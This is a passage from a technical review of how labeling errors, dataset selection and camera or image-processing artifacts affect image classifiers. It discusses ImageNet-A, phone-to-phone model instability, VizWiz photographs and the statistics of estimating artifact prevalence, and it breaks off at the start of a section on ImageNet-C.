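The study treated the expert's labels as correct, and no one could check them against the herd's true positions. It also doesn't show how people label a duplicate with no visible flaws, such as when a panorama contains two equally solid copies of a person. A blurred or transparent caribou at least looks suspicious.

The evidence that HDR ghosts mislead labelers is mostly indirect. Comparing how people label images merged from simultaneous exposures and images merged from staggered ones would isolate the effect of ghosting, as the same comparison would for detectors. Asking labelers how confident they were would show whether they had noticed anything wrong.

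### Majority vote and shared errors

Many datasets collect several labels for each image and keep the most common one. This works well for independent mistakes. If each labeler is wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Now suppose that 5 percent of the images contain an artifact that fools everyone, and that labelers make independent mistakes on the rest:

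| Labelers per image | Error rate, independent mistakes only | Error rate with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.1% |

Adding more labelers cannot bring the last column below 5 percent. Voting can even increase the error rate. If an artifact fools each labeler with 70 percent probability, a majority of five is wrong 84 percent of the time. Similarly, averaging more of the hand-drawn boxes in *Let's Roll* would have reduced their scatter but not their overall difference in size from the automatic ones.

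In the retina study, before discussing the photographs, the three specialists individually found between 74 and 82 percent of the cases that they later agreed were moderate or worse. Their majority vote found 88 percent, and the remaining 12 percent emerged only in discussion. Krause and colleagues found discussion especially useful for identifying artifacts, perhaps because the same dust spot or lens mark recurs in many photographs, so a grader who has recognized it once can point it out to the others.

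Better labels also changed how well a model appeared to perform. Measured against the consensus, raising the resolution of the model's input improved its AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984. Measured against the majority vote, the gain was only about 0.01, because errors in those labels hid most of the improvement.

Discussion among experts doesn't catch every labeling mistake, because they can all make the same one. If all three experts mistake a speck for a microaneurysm, they have no disagreement to discuss. Wrong labels become more common when researchers select images that models get wrong, because a model's correct answer counts as an error if the label is wrong.

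### Soft labels, "cannot tell" and source frames

A soft label records how labelers disagree. If three out of five people see two pedestrians and two see one, the label becomes 60 percent "two" and 40 percent "one", and a model can learn that the image is ambiguous. This works well for transparent ghosts like the caribou, because people disagree about them. If all five people mistake a solid duplicate for a second pedestrian, the label is still 100 percent "two".

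A "cannot tell" option keeps labelers from guessing, though they may disagree about when to use it. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), graders could mark an eye photograph as ungradable. For each of two eye conditions, specialists then had to settle roughly 1,000 disagreements between graders and the algorithm about whether a photograph was gradable.

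Models also need to learn which parts of an image are too unclear to label confidently. *ACDC* offers a score that rewards low confidence on the pixels that annotators found unclear. With full confidence everywhere, the segmentation model DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0. Using its own confidence estimates lowered the score to 67.8, while using the annotators' record of unclear pixels would have raised it to 73.3. At night, that record would have added almost eight points. The model's confidence estimates were evidently a poor guide to which pixels were unclear, although DeepLabv3+ is now an old model.

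Giving labelers the source frames is the most direct remedy for merging and stitching errors. A labeler who sees a pedestrian in the same coat in each of two source photographs can work out why the panorama shows that person twice. For driving scenes, *MUSES* (2024) pairs camera frames with lidar, radar and event camera data, which can provide similar evidence. But people who collect finished photographs from the web usually don't have the source frames, and the extra work takes a lot of time. Annotating one image in *ACDC* took 3.3 hours on average.

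Consulting source frames only when labelers disagree or choose "cannot tell" takes less work, but it would miss every artifact that misleads all of them, so a random sample has to be checked as well. If 5 percent of a dataset's images contain such an artifact, comparing 400 randomly chosen images with their source frames should reveal about 20 of them.

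## Datasets of natural adversarial examples

*Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-A, the best-known collection of images that models get wrong. Such collections should contain plenty of artifacts if cameras and image software cause many model errors. ImageNet-A is a poor place to look for them, mainly because people picked its images by hand for clarity.

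### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They left out rare classes and overlapping ones, such as "honeycomb" and "bee", because they wanted every mistake to be serious, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle rather than confusing two breeds of terrier. They then downloaded photographs with matching tags from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites.

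Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. The team deleted a photograph if either model got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. They also kept at most 15 examples of confusion between any one pair of classes, such as Persian cat and lynx, so that a few common mistakes would not dominate the dataset. From this shortlist, graduate students picked clear images that showed only one class.

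ImageNet-A has 7,500 images across all classes. For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80. Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary photographs, since those 80 are only 0.1 percent of the downloaded dragonfly photographs.

### Scores then and now

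In the original experiments, a newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17 percent of ImageNet-A correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually reached at least 90 percent on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The best data augmentation raised the score to 7.3 percent, and pretraining on about ten times as much labeled data raised it to 11.4 percent. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, reached 28.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students got about 90 percent right.

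The best visual encoders have since caught up with that estimate. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compares several that classify images by matching them to class names, without training on ImageNet's labels:

| Encoder (parameters) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (0.1 billion) | 76.2% | 45.1% | 70.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (0.1 billion) | 78.2% | 55.0% | 73.6% |
| Perception Encoder (0.1 billion) | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
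| SigLIP 2 (1.1 billion) | 85.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder (1.9 billion) | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

The two large encoders do better on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet-A has fewer classes and avoids subtle distinctions. The encoder in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) scored 87.1 percent on ImageNet-A. All of these encoders date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 may well do better.

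Small encoders still fail on many of the images, and so do some models trained to resist attacks. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models, including versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist tiny malicious changes to an image. These versions scored 34.17 percent on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar effect with ResNet-50, whose score fell from 2.17 to 1.68 percent after such training. Resistance to deliberate attacks therefore doesn't seem to help with natural adversarial examples.

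### Unknown objects, detection and odd arrangements

ImageNet-O, from the same paper, tests whether a model becomes less confident when an image shows none of the classes it was trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues took pictures from a larger version of ImageNet, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. They again picked clear images by hand, 2,000 in all. For example, ImageNet-O includes pictures of a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which isn't one of the standard classes, although triceratops is.

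The test mixes these pictures with 10,000 ordinary ones and checks whether the model is less confident about the unknown objects. Random guessing scores 16.7 percent, the share of unknown objects in the mixture, and ResNet-50 scored 16.2 percent. The difficulty comes from what the images show rather than from the camera.

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) extends the idea to object detection. The researchers ran existing detectors on images that already had labeled boxes and looked for confident mistakes. Annotators then removed mislabeled images and objects that were hard to make out, including blurry ones, and relabeled the rest with COCO categories. By shuffling patches inside an object's box, the researchers found that detectors relied heavily on texture and on parts of objects.

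According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ObjectNet's creators crowd-sourced its photographs while controlling the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. They did not select photographs based on model errors. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the dataset as 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

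An ObjectNet score is easier to interpret than an ImageNet-A score because it measures accuracy on photographs of a known kind. ImageNet-A scores depend on which model filtered the images, and they also exaggerate progress. Between the smallest and largest Perception Encoder, accuracy rose by 30 points on ImageNet-A but only 16 on ObjectNet and 7 on ImageNet.

### How many hard images are the camera's fault

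There is no published count of stitching, rolling-shutter or HDR errors in any of these datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described the causes of error they noticed, none of which was a camera or image-processing artifact. Models relied too much on color and texture, overgeneralized a concept (from tricycles to anything with circles), or used the background, such as by associating snow with shovels.

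These datasets aren't good evidence that artifacts rarely cause errors, because both teams that filtered for errors also filtered for clarity. A photograph with heavy blur, block patterns or a transparent ghost could fool ResNet-50 and still fail the human check. An artifact that looks natural would pass the check but might not cause an error, since a photograph in which a bad stitch shows the same dog twice still belongs to the class "dog".

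In one of the original ImageNet-A experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of the dataset, and its accuracy on the other 20 percent stayed below 2 percent. This is weak evidence against a few recurring artifacts having caused most of the errors, because training on about 6,000 examples should probably have helped if they had. But the same argument would count against misleading backgrounds, which the team observed, so the training may have been too limited to fix either problem.

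*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) has the most detailed record of the causes of model errors, but it covers ordinary ImageNet pictures rather than natural adversarial examples. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical pictures of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background, color, size and occlusion (something blocking the object). None of the factors covers stitching, rolling shutter, HDR merging or compression.

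The factors closest to camera artifacts are "brighter" and "darker", which could reflect exposure. One or the other was the main difference in 168 images, about 0.3 percent, whereas pose or background was the main difference in almost 30,000. Not all 168 can be counted as camera effects, because a dark picture may just show a dark room. Annotators could also describe differences in their own words, but the most common one-word answers were terms like "close-up" and "grass", and none named an artifact.

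To find out which factors go with mistakes, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues calculated

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A ratio of 2 means that a model fails twice as often when the factor is present. One vision transformer had its highest ratios, between 2.02 and 2.11, for unusual texture, occlusion and unusual subtypes of a class. "Texture" refers to the object's own texture, such as that of a sheared sheep, not to grain or noise reduction. Differences in brightness were among the factors that caused relatively little trouble across the models tested.

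On ImageNet, the known causes of error are mostly in the scene. If a table hides part of a chair, for example, any camera at that spot would miss the hidden part, and a better ISP couldn't recover it. However, most of ImageNet's photographs predate HDR+ and all predate generative zoom, so they can't show how often current phones cause errors.

Processing may also contribute to errors on images that look fine. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a model confidently classified a picture of something else as a banana, and changing the picture's colors corrected the mistake. A camera with a different white balance might have had the same effect. Nobody can tell from a single photograph whether another camera would have changed the answer, so annotating ImageNet-A more thoroughly would only partly establish how much processing contributes to its errors. Establishing this requires several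 captures of the same subject, as in ImageNet-ES, for which Baek and colleagues varied the camera settings.

### A test that favors the other model

Selecting images that one model gets wrong makes that model look worse than others. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 200 of the same 1,000 photographs, including 100 that both get wrong. The models are equally accurate overall, but on the 200 photographs that A misclassified, A scores zero and B scores 50 percent. Selecting the photographs that B misclassified would reverse the scores.

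Networks similar to the one used to filter ImageNet-A had only a small advantage over it. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 2.17 percent accuracy, and DenseNet-121, a related design, reached about 2 percent, so these models made mostly the same mistakes. Other designs may have had a larger advantage. A small vision transformer scored 19.0 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for an improved ResNet of similar size. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the transformer's training with blended images explains the gap, but filtering with ResNets could also have contributed.

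### Wrong labels among the failures

Selecting images that a model misclassifies also collects images with wrong labels. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1 percent of them have the wrong label, and a model gets 99 percent of the others right. It makes 99 real mistakes on the 9,900 correctly labeled images. If it also disagrees with all 100 wrong labels, it is scored as making 199 mistakes, about half of which are due to wrong labels.

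More generally, if w is the share of wrong labels, d the chance that the model disagrees with a wrong label, and e its error rate on correctly labeled images, then

share of apparent mistakes with a wrong label = w × d / (w × d + (1 − w) × e)

The example assumes that d is 1, meaning the model always disagrees with a wrong label. Real models don't. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested public classifiers on ImageNet images that other researchers had relabeled, and the typical classifier disagreed with only 53 percent of the wrong labels. With 1 percent wrong labels, the two assumptions give:

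| Accuracy on correctly labeled images | Wrong labels among apparent mistakes, d = 1 | Wrong labels among apparent mistakes, d = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 84% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, because real mistakes become rarer while the wrong labels remain.

Models probably agree with wrong labels because their training labels contain the same kinds of errors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabeled 31,250 ImageNet validation images. In 2,972 of them, the original label was wrong but another ImageNet class was present. The paper's scores imply that EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, repeated the wrong label for about 60 percent of these images. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, did so for about 38 percent.

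Guo measured how much more common wrong labels are among images that classifiers get wrong. In the relabeled validation set, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28 percent among the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and 61 percent among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Only 11 percent of those 1,892 images were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, which is what a hard test is supposed to contain.

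ImageNet-A has avoided most of this problem. Guo had one annotator label 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images the annotator could decide on, 10 percent had a wrong label (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 16 percent), about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. This estimate is uncertain because the error rate for all 200 images could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent, depending on how many of the 60 undecided images are mislabeled. When Guo applied a similar ResNet-50 filter to ordinary ImageNet images without any manual selection, 24.1 percent of the remaining labels were wrong, so the graduate students' checks probably removed many errors from ImageNet-A.

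If 10 percent of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, a model that always identified the correct object would score 90 percent. The largest Perception Encoder scored 92.6 percent, so some of its predictions would have to match wrong labels. A difference of a point or two between the best models may therefore reflect which wrong labels their predictions match.

ImageNet-O has a similar flaw. Its pictures are supposed to contain no objects from the standard ImageNet classes, but Guo cites an inspection that found such objects in 20 percent of them. The test penalizes a model for confidently naming one of these objects, even though the model is right.

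Correcting the labels can change scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on the scoring rule. With the new labels from Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4 to 82.4 percent, while EVA-02's stayed at about 90. But their scoring rule accepts any ImageNet object in the picture and counts every answer as correct for the 4.3 percent of images with no valid class. On ImageNet-Hard, another dataset of images selected for model errors, Guo found that accepting the new labels in addition to the old ones raised the best model's score by 8.0 points, while accepting only the new labels and leaving out images without a valid class raised it by 1.0.

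Label errors also complicate the search for artifacts. If a ghost or a dust speck misleads the labeler but the model classifies the image correctly, the dataset records a model failure, and anyone who later sees the artifact could easily blame it for that failure. Checking the label first would prevent this. Guo started with 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that, according to two independent relabelings, showed only the labeled class. Another 36 models not used in the selection scored 44 percent on these 444 images and 22 percent on all 5,735, so the checked images were still hard.

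### Neighboring video frames

Video provides several images of nearly the same scene to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that predictions for a swimming alligator changed erratically from frame to frame and included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built two datasets to measure this effect, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. They contain 57,897 frames in 3,139 sets, and human experts checked that the frames within each set looked alike. Requiring a model to classify every frame in a set correctly, instead of just one, lowered accuracy by a median of 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. Three detection models lost a median of 14 points of mean average precision, partly because they misplaced bounding boxes.

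These drops are larger than the risk for any single frame. A set has about 18 frames on average. If a model had an independent 1 percent chance of error on each, it would make at least one mistake in

1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 0.17

or 17 percent of sets. Errors in neighboring frames tend to occur together, so the real risk per frame is probably higher than 1 percent, but it can still be far below 16. The stricter count is suitable for a system that acts on every frame, while a system that averages its answers over a second of video would avoid many of these mistakes.

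*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) used video frames to test models trained to recognize 23 kinds of object. When a model got one frame right, it was more likely to get another right if the two were closer in time, and so usually more similar.

The camera or video compression may cause some of these changed answers. Motion blur varies as an object speeds up or slows down, and compression can leave different errors in neighboring frames. But the object also turns and the background shifts, and neither dataset separates these causes. Filming a motionless object from a tripod under steady light would remove the changes in the scene. If a model's answer still changed between frames, the cause would have to be sensor noise, automatic camera adjustments or compression.

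## How often artifacts occur in use

A test with a tripod and a motionless object can show that a camera changes a model's answers, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. That depends on how often the mechanism behind an artifact operates, how often it leaves a visible artifact, and how often the artifact changes a decision. These rates can be very different. For example, most phone photographs come from a rolling shutter, but an object has to move fast before it visibly leans, and a leaning car is still easy to recognize. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 phone photographs come from a rolling shutter, 100 show a visible lean, and a model misclassifies one because of it.

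Phones also merge frames by default, and according to *Deepfakes* (2025), users can only partly control this, especially in poor light. The paper also found that most detectors of AI-generated images were less accurate on raw photographs from recent iPhones. Those photographs must differ in some way from the detectors' training images, but the result doesn't show how many contained a ghost or other visible artifact.

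### Added error

The effect of an artifact on a model's overall error rate is

added error = prevalence × (error rate with the artifact − error rate without it)

where prevalence is the share of images that have the artifact. If an artifact occurs in 0.1 percent of images and raises the error rate by 50 percentage points, it adds 0.05 points overall, or 5 mistakes per 10,000 images. An artifact that occurs in 30 percent of images and raises the error rate by only 1 point adds 0.3 points, or 30 mistakes per 10,000. The common, mild artifact therefore causes six times as many mistakes.

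The error rates with and without an artifact have to come from otherwise similar images. Grainy photographs mostly show dark scenes, which are harder to recognize even without grain, so comparing them with daytime photographs would make grain look more harmful than it is.

Added error is also a net figure. If an artifact makes a model wrong on 5 percent of images and right on another 5 percent it would otherwise have missed, the added error is zero, even though 10 percent of the model's answers have changed.

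### Five phones and one model

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021) measured these changes directly in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They mounted five phones (an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and one model each from HTC, LG and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The screen displayed pictures from a set of 1,537 of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. The phones took 68,125 photographs of them in total, from five angles. MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, then classified the photographs using the same weights every time, and the researchers checked its answers by hand.

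For 14 to 17 percent of the pictures, the model was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on at least one other's, although its accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59 and 64 percent. Cidon and colleagues called this percentage instability.

Some instability occurs even with a single phone. In one example, the Galaxy S10 took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart without anyone touching it, and the model classified the bottle as a "bubble" in one of them. But instability was much lower within one phone than across phones, so random noise can't explain most of the disagreement.

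The team changed one step at a time to find the causes. The first three tests below used raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung. In the last test, the team ran the model on five other phones, using an existing set of pictures.

| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85, 50 | 54.0%, 54.3%, 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
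| Software that converts raw files | ImageMagick, Photoshop | 54.75%, 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Phone that runs the model | Five phones | Not reported | 0.64% |

The small difference in the last row apparently came from JPEG decoding, because two of the phones decoded the files into different pixel values. With PNG files, all five phones gave the same answers, which fits the *SysNoise* results on decoding.

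The instability figures are hard to compare because the tests used different numbers of versions. Suppose a model has an independent 90 percent chance of being right on each photograph of a scene. With two photographs, it will get one right and one wrong 18 percent of the time. With five, it will get some right and some wrong 41 percent of the time. The 14.11 percent from two programs is therefore a stronger effect than the 9.66 percent from four file formats. However, the two programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, were substitutes for phone ISPs, which the team could not access, and two real phones may differ more or less than these programs do.

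### Why average accuracy hid the disagreements

Average accuracy measures how many answers are right but not which ones. Suppose two phones photograph the same 100 scenes. A model is right on scenes 1 to 60 with the first phone and on scenes 9 to 68 with the second. Its accuracy is 60 percent with both, but on 16 scenes it is right with only one of the phones.

We can split the result for the two conversion programs in the same way. The accuracy gap was 4.79 points and the instability 14.11 percent. If both figures cover the same photographs, the model was right only on the ImageMagick version for about 9.5 percent of them and only on the Photoshop version for about 4.7 percent. In the JPEG test, average accuracy rose by half a point when quality dropped from 100 to 50. The formula for added error would therefore make compression look slightly helpful, although it affected whether the model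 was right on 7.6 percent of the photographs.

Every unstable scene includes at least one wrong answer, so instability can't exceed the sum of the model's error rates across the phones. With five phones and 60 percent accuracy, that sum is above 100 percent and sets no useful limit. At 99 percent accuracy, instability can be at most 5 percent. A current model that recognizes nearly every bottle and backpack would therefore have much lower instability on the same test. The 14 to 17 percent is best treated as a historical baseline for one small model that had low accuracy on these pictures.

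The model had low confidence on most unstable pictures, whether its answer was right or wrong, so a small change in the pixels was enough to change the answer. In a noticeable minority of cases, though, it was very confident about one phone's picture and unsure about another's.

Cidon and colleagues also tried to reduce instability between the Samsung and the iPhone, which was 7.22 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the Samsung photographs. Training the model to produce similar embeddings for both phones' photographs of the same picture lowered it to 3.91 percent, or 4.22 percent with only ten iPhone photographs per class. They report a reduction of about 75 percent, but this seems to be relative to the model before any fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best method reduced instability by 46 percent.

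Converting both phones' raw files with the same software helped less, lowering instability by an average of 11.5 percent. Counting a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the model's top three lowered it by about 30 percent. That may be good enough for a search tool, but not for a system that has to act on one answer.

### Later tests with phones

More recent studies have measured how much accuracy differs between phones, rather than instability. For *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) used nine phones from Samsung, LG and Google to photograph pictures from 12 ImageNet classes on a monitor. They trained a model on photographs from one phone and tested it on photographs from the others. Accuracy fell by 19.4 percent on average, and by 1.0 to 50.7 percent depending on the pair of phones.

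Few developers would train a model on photographs from a single phone. When Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues trained on a mix of photographs that roughly matched the phones' market shares, accuracy was 3.2 to 16.9 percent lower on the seven less common phones than on the two most common ones. Users of less common phones could therefore get worse results without lowering the overall average accuracy much.

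The study also found that models transferred even less well between phones when they used unprocessed raw data. Phone ISPs differ, but they still make photographs from different sensors more alike. This is consistent with Cidon and colleagues' finding that raw files helped, because they processed the files from both phones with the same software.

In a narrower task, the differences can be small. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compared accuracy on photographs from two phones across 13 classes of waste. Accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points in 11 of the classes, but by 9.7 to 27.6 points for mango peel and potato peel. The paper attributes these larger differences to one phone having photographed all the hardest objects. This is plausible, but it also means that the phones photographed different objects, so the study can't separate the effect of the phone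 from that of the object. Strong JPEG compression lowered the better of two classifiers' scores, which weight every class equally, from 97.99 to 96.71.

Difficult lighting can have a much larger effect. In *Measurement Plasticity*, a version of CLIP classified 87.6 percent of the original pictures correctly. When a camera with automatic exposure photographed the same kind of pictures under two sets of lighting conditions, CLIP classified only 49.0 percent of the photographs correctly under one set and 37.7 percent under the other. Researchers chose those conditions to test the camera, so the figures are evidence of how much bad lighting can matter, but not of how often people take photographs in it.

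### Photographs taken by blind people

Estimating how often artifacts occur requires photographs that people took for their own purposes. Some of the best data come from VizWiz, an app through which blind people send photographs to remote helpers, often with a question. Blind photographers can't check a picture for blur before sending it, whereas web collections contain mostly pictures that someone looked at and decided to share.

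Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, had five crowdworkers examine each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs. A flaw counted if at least two of them reported it. Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, later tested 100 classifiers on 8,900 of the photographs and compared accuracy on flawed and clean ones:

| Flaw | Share of photographs, Chiu and colleagues | Average loss of accuracy, Bafghi and Gurari |
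|---|---|---|
| Blur | 41.0% | 6.0 points |
| Too dark | 5.6% | 5.3 points |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 11.1 points |
| Poor framing | 55.6% | 7.5 points |
| Rotated | 17.5% | 14.6 points |
| Something in the way | 3.6% | 17.5 points |

The last three flaws come from how someone held or pointed the phone, so they are not artifacts, even though two of them had the largest effects on accuracy. The figures for dark, bright and obstructed photographs are less certain because the classification set has only 169 to 320 of each.

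Of the photographs that Bafghi and Gurari used, 7,147 had quality labels, and 2,528 of these were blurry. Blur therefore added about 0.35 × 6.0, or 2.1 points, to the average error rate. Overexposure had a larger effect on each overexposed photograph but added only about 0.5 points, because it occurred in 4.5 percent of the labeled photographs. These are rough estimates, since many blurry photographs also had poor framing, which could have caused some of the errors.

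The comparison also understates the difference between clean and flawed photographs, because a photograph counted as both if two workers reported a flaw and two others reported none. Of the 7,147 photographs, 3,949 counted as clean and 5,193 as flawed, so at least 1,995 belong to both groups. Even so, every classifier lost between 6.7 and 12.8 points on the flawed group.

The number of votes required can change a prevalence estimate several times over. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) reports how many of the five workers considered each photograph too poor to describe:

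| Votes required | Share of photographs too poor to describe |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 31.5% |
| At least 2 | 14.8% |
| At least 3 | 8.9% |
| At least 4 | 5.3% |
| All 5 | 2.2% |

Using the two-vote threshold, Chiu and colleagues found that 71.0 percent of the photographs too poor to describe were blurry. Combined with the overall rate of blur, this means that about 26 percent of blurry photographs were too poor to describe. In the other 74 percent, most workers could still say what the picture showed.

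Rates also differ between user groups and between studies. In a diary study of blind and low-vision people, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) found that 92 percent of 316 entries had a clear photograph but 64 percent had poor lighting. These results differ from VizWiz partly because the diary study counted shadows and backlit subjects as poor lighting. Newer phones may also focus better.

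VizWiz provides a little evidence on rarer artifacts. Workers could describe any flaw that wasn't on the list, and only 0.8 percent of photographs had such a flaw, so obvious ghosts and seams were probably rare in this collection. But workers would have missed a clean duplicate, and the photographs all predate generative zoom on phones.

### Recognizing products

Vision-language models in 2025 still made many errors on flawed photographs. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products that they could identify, sometimes after searching online. GPT-4.1 correctly described the product in 98.5 percent of the clean photographs and 74.9 percent of the flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.7 and 71.7 percent. Two open models scored only 44.1 and 36.1 percent on the flawed photographs.

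Blur was especially harmful when combined with other flaws. GPT-4.1 was right on 78.3 percent of photographs that were only blurry and 89.1 percent of those that were only rotated, but on 57.3 percent of those that were both. The last figure comes from only 75 photographs. Blurry text on a package is harder to read when it is also sideways. Current models are much stronger and may have closed part of the gap.

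These results should not be combined with the prevalence figures from Chiu and colleagues, because the two describe different photographs. Multiplying the 41.0 percent rate of blur by GPT-4.1's 20-point loss, for example, would give a misleading 8.3 points of added error. Chiu and colleagues needed only two votes to count a photograph as blurry, while Garg and colleagues built their flawed group from photographs in which at least four workers had reported a flaw. Garg and colleagues also used separate sets of clean and flawed photographs, and the products in the flawed set may have been harder to recognize even without the flaws.

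### Street images and incident records

Collections of street photographs give a rough idea of how often images are stitched. *Global Streetscapes* (2024) gathered 10 million images that volunteers in 688 cities uploaded to Mapillary and KartaView, two services for sharing street views. About 8.5 percent were in the formats used for 360-degree panoramas, which cameras usually stitch together from the views of several lenses. Annotators labeled more than 10,000 of the images for overall quality, glare and windshield reflections, but not for seams, so the share with a visible stitching error is unknown.

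The project also shows the risk of using a model to measure prevalence. Its glare classifier was 94.1 percent accurate, but the published scores imply that only about 3 percent of the test images had glare, so always answering "no glare" would have been about 97 percent accurate. The scores also imply that the classifier found about 44 percent of the images with glare and raised a false alarm on 4.4 percent of the others. It therefore reported glare in about 5.5 percent of all images, nearly twice the true share.

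A correction is possible if a hand-labeled sample provides the classifier's error rates:

prevalence = (share reported − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases found − false alarm rate)

The estimated prevalence here is (5.5 − 4.4) / (44 − 4.4), or about 2.8 percent. If the false alarm rate in a new city is 5.0 percent instead of 4.4, the same 5.5 percent report rate implies a prevalence of only 1.3 percent. When artifacts are rare, a small change in the false alarm rate can affect the report rate more than the artifacts themselves do.

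Direct counts of stitching artifacts are harder to find. The 18 percent ghost rate in the caribou mosaics is one, but moving herds in overlapping drone photographs are an unusually difficult case. The microscope slide estimate covers only how many cells touch a tile boundary, and the Austroads audit of road signs did not separate flicker from other causes, so neither gives a rate of visible artifacts.

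Artifact rates are hard to estimate from known incidents. Even in the well-documented Xerox case, nobody knows how many digits the scanners replaced or how many pages they copied correctly. People noticed errors mainly when a number looked implausible, so most errors that produced plausible numbers probably remain undiscovered.

If a car runs a red light, investigators would need the original frames and the model's output to tell whether the camera missed the lamp's pulses or recorded a lit lamp that the model misread. A report that the car failed to detect the signal would fit either explanation.

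### Rare artifacts and serious harm

Measuring a rare artifact takes a large sample. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a random sample needs about 30,000 images to contain 30 cases. A sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none, so someone could easily conclude that the artifact doesn't occur. Even 30 cases give only a rough estimate of its effect. If a model gets 15 of them wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate on such images runs from about 33 to 67 percent.

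A small effect is hard to measure even when the artifact is common. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10 and 11 percent, researchers need about 15,000 images with the artifact and 15,000 without it. Photographing the same scenes with and without the artifact can reduce that number considerably, because differences between scenes no longer add noise.

Sampling the kinds of images most likely to contain an artifact can also help. Suppose 2 percent of a collection's images are panoramas and 5 percent of those contain a duplicated person, so the overall prevalence is 0.1 percent. A random sample of 600 panoramas should contain about 30 cases, and multiplying the measured rate by 2 percent gives the prevalence in the whole collection. This only works if researchers can identify the panoramas, and a search by label would miss short sweeps like the wedding-dress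 photograph.

The number of mistakes also doesn't measure how much harm they do. In the earlier comparison, the rare artifact caused 5 extra mistakes per 10,000 images and the common one caused 30, so the rare artifact does more harm overall if each of its mistakes is more than six times as harmful. Missing a pedestrian is far more than six times as harmful as putting a dog in the wrong photo album. Harm also varies within a single app. A blind user who gets the wrong flavor of soup loses little, while one who gets the wrong medicine could be in danger. Garg and colleagues cite a study in which only 46 percent of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible.

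A rare artifact can also occur often in absolute terms. A car camera that takes 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so an artifact that affects 0.1 percent of frames appears in 108 of them. If these are scattered, the car can use the frames before and after each one to correct the error. If they all show the same electronic sign, the car may misread that sign for more than three seconds, as may other cars with the same camera.

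## Robustness tests with software corruptions and real cameras

Some artifacts are too rare in ordinary photographs to test, so researchers damage images on purpose. Most use software to add degradations, called synthetic corruptions, to existing images. This takes little work, and the images already have labels, but the damage may not resemble what a camera produces. Some researchers therefore rephotograph the same pictures with a real camera under controlled conditions.

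### ImageNet-C

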